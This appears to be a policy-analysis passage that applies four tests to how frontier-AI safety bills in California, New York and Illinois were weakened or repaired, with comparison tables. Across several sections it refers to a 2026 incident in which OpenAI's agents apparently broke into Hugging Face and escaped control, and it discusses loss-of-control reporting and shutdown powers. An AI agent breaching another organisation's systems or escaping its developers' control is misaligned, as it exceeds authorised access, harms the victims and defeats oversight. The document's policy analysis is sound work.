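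These groups also get provisions they ask for. EDRi and its allies campaigned for the registration duty that negotiators kept in the EU act. Their request is documented, but its effect is inferred, as BDI's is, because Parliament and the Council may have had their own reasons to keep the duty.

A company's position can also change after a law passes. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, found the company's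 account of its earlier support "a little funny" but welcomed the request.

OpenAI's definition would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. As worded, it would not cover outsiders stealing a developer's own weights, which is the gap that the September 2025 amendments opened. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether legislators had time to act on it. Because OpenAI published the date and the wording, anyone can compare them with the next amendment to SB 53.

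## Deciding whether a bill was hollowed out

Legislators have hollowed out a bill if they removed cases that its sponsors wrote it to address but left its stated purpose unchanged. After comparing the drafts and tracing the requests, a reader can use four tests to help decide this: whether the final text still reaches the cases in the bill's findings, how many companies it covers, whether a known incident would trigger a duty, and whether anyone outside a company can verify that the company complies.

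### The four tests and how they go wrong

The first test is to list the dangers described in the findings or the sponsor's memo, then check that the bill's definitions cover each one and that a duty addresses it. If the findings mention stolen models, some clause should require companies to address model theft. Counting deleted words is quicker but unreliable. New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act ran to 455 lines, more than twice the length of the law it replaced, according to the San Francisco Public Press, yet it removed several of that law's main duties.

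The first draft is a poor baseline too. SB 53's first draft didn't require safety frameworks, and SB 1047's included an exemption that a committee rightly deleted. Sponsors can also write findings broadly, because findings bind nobody. A finding that AI could help someone make a weapon doesn't commit the sponsor to regulating every chemistry model, so a memo or expert report is often a better guide to what the sponsor wanted.

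A count of covered companies is most useful when it names them and gives a date. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies under SB 53: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, with a combined market value of nearly $5.7 trillion. Five may be enough if those are the companies building the most dangerous models. The names let the reader check whether a company the sponsor meant to cover has dropped out. A bill can also be weakened without the count changing. Lab A, the imaginary company with no revenue, stayed under the RAISE Act after the amendments but lost most of its duties.

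For the third test, the reader writes down the facts of an incident and applies the bill's clauses to them. Hindsight can make this test unfair. Nobody drafting SB 53 in 2025 knew that OpenAI's agents would hack Hugging Face a year later, so a failure to cover that incident may show only a lack of foresight. Theft of a model's weights is a fairer case, because SB 53's July draft covered it and legislators then removed it. The reader should also check whether the law would have been in force on the day of the incident.

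The last test is to name a person who could discover a violation, such as an auditor, an official or an employee, and the documents that person could see. Publishing a plan doesn't pass, because a company can ignore even a good one. Voluntary access is weak too. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face hack but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local (2026). Even a compulsory audit proves little if the auditor only checks whether the company followed a plan it wrote itself.

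Adding the four results into a single score would be a mistake, because a bill meant to give early warning has lost its purpose if it fails the third test, however many companies it covers.

### A worksheet for the RAISE Act

The table applies the tests to the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it and as New York amended it. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the changes to the safety plans and penalties, and City & State covers the release ban and the reporting rules.

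| Test | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer explains in its safety plan how it handles the risk | Weaker |
| Purpose: size of a disaster | 100 deaths or serious injuries | 50 | Stronger |
| Purpose: harm from lawful federal activity | Covered | Exempt | Weaker |
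| Companies with full duties | More than $100 million spent on training | More than $500 million in revenue; lighter duties for other frontier developers | Mixed |
| Incident: spies copy weights, nobody hurt yet | Probably reportable | Not reportable | Weaker |
| Incident: the Hugging Face hack | Probably reportable | Arguable, and the act was not yet in force | Weaker |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | Same |
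| Verification: safety plan | Due before release | Due, but not necessarily before release | Weaker |
| Verification: state oversight | Existing agencies | New AI office in the state's financial regulator | Stronger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker |

The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue, that is a drop from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent. The largest developers earn billions, so breaking the law could cost them less than employing a small safety team. The lower figures match California's, and $10 million would be excessive for a late form. But a court can always impose less than the maximum, so the maximum only needs to suit the worst violation.

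The release ban was the strongest duty in the passed version. City & State reports that the agreed text only requires developers to provide a warning in their safety plans. It was reasonable to complain that the ban's term "unreasonable risk" was vague, because a developer would have had to guess how a court would read it. Legislators could have defined the risk or let the state write guidance, but they dropped the ban instead.

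Sponsors counted the 72-hour deadline as a victory, but the new definition of an incident means it applies to far fewer events. The passed version also required a report when a developer believed a threat was imminent, according to City & State. The amended version applies once a developer reasonably believes an incident has already occurred.

The new office is a gain because officials whose job is to oversee AI developers are more likely to read safety plans closely than officials in a department with other work to do. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor, told City & State that the office has broader authority than its counterpart in California.

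The amendments also delayed the act from 19 March 2026 to 1 January 2027, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between those dates. Under the version that Hochul signed, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack to New York within three days. Either the new definition or the later date was enough to remove that duty.

The change on stolen weights matters most for the verdict. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the Public Press that the sponsors had covered theft without requiring harm because they "intended to close a loophole". He said this after the deal, when the sponsors had reason to stress what they had tried to do, but the June 2025 text supports him. The amendments therefore removed a case that the sponsors had deliberately included, while the law's title stayed the same, which fits the definition of hollowing. The loss of the release ban fits it too. The change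 to the size test is harder to condemn, because the amended act added a lighter tier for developers that the old cost test might eventually have missed.

According to the Public Press, the sponsors promised "nation-leading protections" in their press release of 19 December 2025 but did not mention the agreed rewrite. Hochul's signing memo did refer to clarifications, and City & State reported the deal.

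### SB 53 under the same tests

SB 53 does fairly well on the first test. Senator Scott Wiener's office justified the bill by citing two growing dangers, AI that helps novices make weapons and AI that escapes its developers' control. The enacted definition of catastrophic risk includes both, so large developers still have to plan for them. The bill's incident rules fell short of its purpose, because a developer can lose control of a model without having to report it.

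The changes to the bill weakened verification most. The expert group Newsom convened had made outside audits one of its main recommendations, and the July 2025 draft required them. The September amendments removed that requirement, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that month. The final text also lets a developer black out trade secrets in its published safety framework if it gives a reason, but no state agency has the right to read the hidden passages. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general that right, and so would New York's bill as passed, except where federal law protected the information. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that no disclosure would be better than redactions that companies had to explain, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

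Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had been in force for seven months.

Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The fine punishes a company for breaking the act's rules on safety plans and reports, and a company that caused a disaster could also face lawsuits, so the Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which is $1 million divided by 50 casualties, is misleading. The fairer objection is that $1 million will not worry a company worth hundreds of billions, so the state has to rely on the company's concern for its reputation.

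### Illinois's audits

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California had deleted. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, closely follows the California and New York model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require such audits.

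On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text of SB 315, so earlier versions would be useless for comparison. A second replacement followed eight days later. The table compares the audit rules in the first replacement, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with those in the second.

| Question | 11 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
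| When do audits start? | 2027 | 2028 |
| Who can be an auditor? | Any third party, using best practices | Someone with proven competence, no financial interest in the developer, and a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| What can the auditor see? | Unredacted material, as necessary | All material reasonably necessary, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking |
| What must the auditor report? | Any noncompliance, with a detailed assessment | Whether the developer "substantially complied", material deviations, methods and conflicts of interest |
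| What can the state see? | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with the developer's redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons |

The delay and the state's reduced access weakened the bill. The rules on auditors strengthened it, though they came partly from an opponent's objection, so a change that an opponent wants does not always weaken a bill. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complaining that nothing in the text would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Under the 11 May text, a developer could have hired a firm that it partly owned. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that the later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a group that had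 supported the audits.

The signed law kept the audits, which start on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

Illinois therefore has the strongest verification of the three states, because someone outside the company will see what it has blacked out. But the auditor checks whether a developer followed the act's rules and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Illinois also has California's gap on stolen weights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit duty could make the Illinois act more exposed to a federal challenge than California's or New York's.

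### Whether a narrow law is better than a vetoed one

Arguments about compromise often mix up Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 with Wiener's decision to accept much less in SB 53 in 2025. Someone can believe the veto was a mistake and still believe Wiener was right to take what he could get a year later, as Wiener himself seems to.

The sponsors' case is that if a governor will veto anything stronger, the alternative to a narrow law is no law, and even a weak duty to publish a safety plan gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called SB 53's transparency rules "evidence-generating policy", meaning they would show legislators what to regulate next. Assemblymember Alex Bores said New York had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes told the Public Press that he was happy with the result but that "the battle over AI safety is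 only just beginning". He also said he meant to try again on the parts that Hochul's office had insisted on.

New York's sponsors had leverage after Hochul signed the stronger version, because it would have become enforceable in March 2026 if legislators had never passed the amendments. Polls also showed that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. But Hochul signed it because legislators had promised to amend it. If Bores and Gounardes had broken that promise, she would have had good reason to veto their next bill, and other governors' offices would have noticed. Their real chance to hold out was before she signed, but that was also when the risk of a veto was highest.

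Some critics argue that the loss of SB 1047 delayed AI regulation. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would, very roughly, have "sped up state AI policy by about two years". Nathan Calvin, whose previous organization sponsored the bill, said that California could by now have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures against loss of control. Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. No court ever interpreted the bill, so his reading is untested, but it did require audits from 2026, and auditors might already have been working at OpenAI when the agents got out.

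The other argument is that a narrow law can get in the way of a better one. Politicians can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and other states copy the text with its gaps, as New York and Illinois both did with the incident definition. Andrews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended RAISE Act, saying that similar laws in two large states were good for policy. A company that prefers weak rules benefits when they become the standard.

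Illinois is evidence for both sides. It copied California's gap but restored the audits, ten months after California had decided to do without them. Illinois had enacted them by 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so a state could require audits without a scandal prompting it. California's law probably made that easier, because companies had already accepted most of the text and the debate in Illinois could focus on adding audits. The timing also counts against the claim that SB 53's sponsors had to give up audits permanently.

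Nobody can say whether SB 53's sponsors had to give up audits in 2025. Newsom had vetoed a bill with audits the year before, which was a strong warning, but no public record shows that he demanded their removal from SB 53. A sponsor who defends a cut as necessary to get a bill signed should be able to say who required it.

### California's attempts at repair

Accepting a narrow law does less harm if legislators usually fix such laws later. California's record in 2026 is the best evidence so far of whether they do, and it is mixed.

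The first requests came after the hack. OpenAI proposed monitoring rules in August and also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security. Legislators evidently did not widen the reporting rules before their session ended, because on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen them. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom also asked for proposals on outside evaluation, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency. He had rejected versions of these when he vetoed SB 1047.

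That year Newsom had also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organizations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. The table compares them with the vetoed bill and the law in force, using the summary of the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

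| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in force | Recommendations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | None | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its model | No such duty | Verified shutdown plans; state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | Developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
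| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | More kinds of incident |

The recommendations go further than SB 1047 in places. They would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare before the bills passed. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. A special session would let new laws take effect immediately, but Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call one. None of these proposals was law in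 early December.

Newsom's office treats all this as the law working as planned. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and the law does require the state to review it every year. But SB 53 did not produce the evidence that led to the September order, since the public learned of the hack from the two companies. California would probably have reconsidered its rules after that summer even without an AI safety law. SB 53 contributed a specific gap to point to, and an office whose deputy director had to explain that gap to legislators.

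Scott Singer and colleagues (2026) are more positive about SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe a dilemma in which regulating early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people unprotected. They see SB 53 as a way out, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while the government builds the means to check it. They call the law a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers now works at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and another works at Anthropic, which the law covers.

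Their argument is a good defense of a light law, but it depends on the provisions that legislators cut in September 2025. A law that generates evidence needs reports of near misses and someone who can check what companies publish. SB 53 could have generated that evidence even with small fines and no release ban. Without audits or early reports, it collects mostly what companies are willing to publish about themselves. The late edits therefore weakened SB 53 more than they would have weakened a law that relied on heavy penalties.

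Strengthening a narrow law later also depends on Congress leaving the states free to act, and the FRONTIER Act would not leave them free on auditing or incident reporting. A sponsor who accepts a narrow bill on the promise of fixing it later is assuming that nobody will block the fix.

The new California bills will need the same four tests. The September order asked for reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which would cover agents escaping from a test but not spies copying a model's weights. Legislators could therefore fix the gap for escaped agents, which embarrassed them in 2026, without fixing the gap for stolen weights that they created in 2025.
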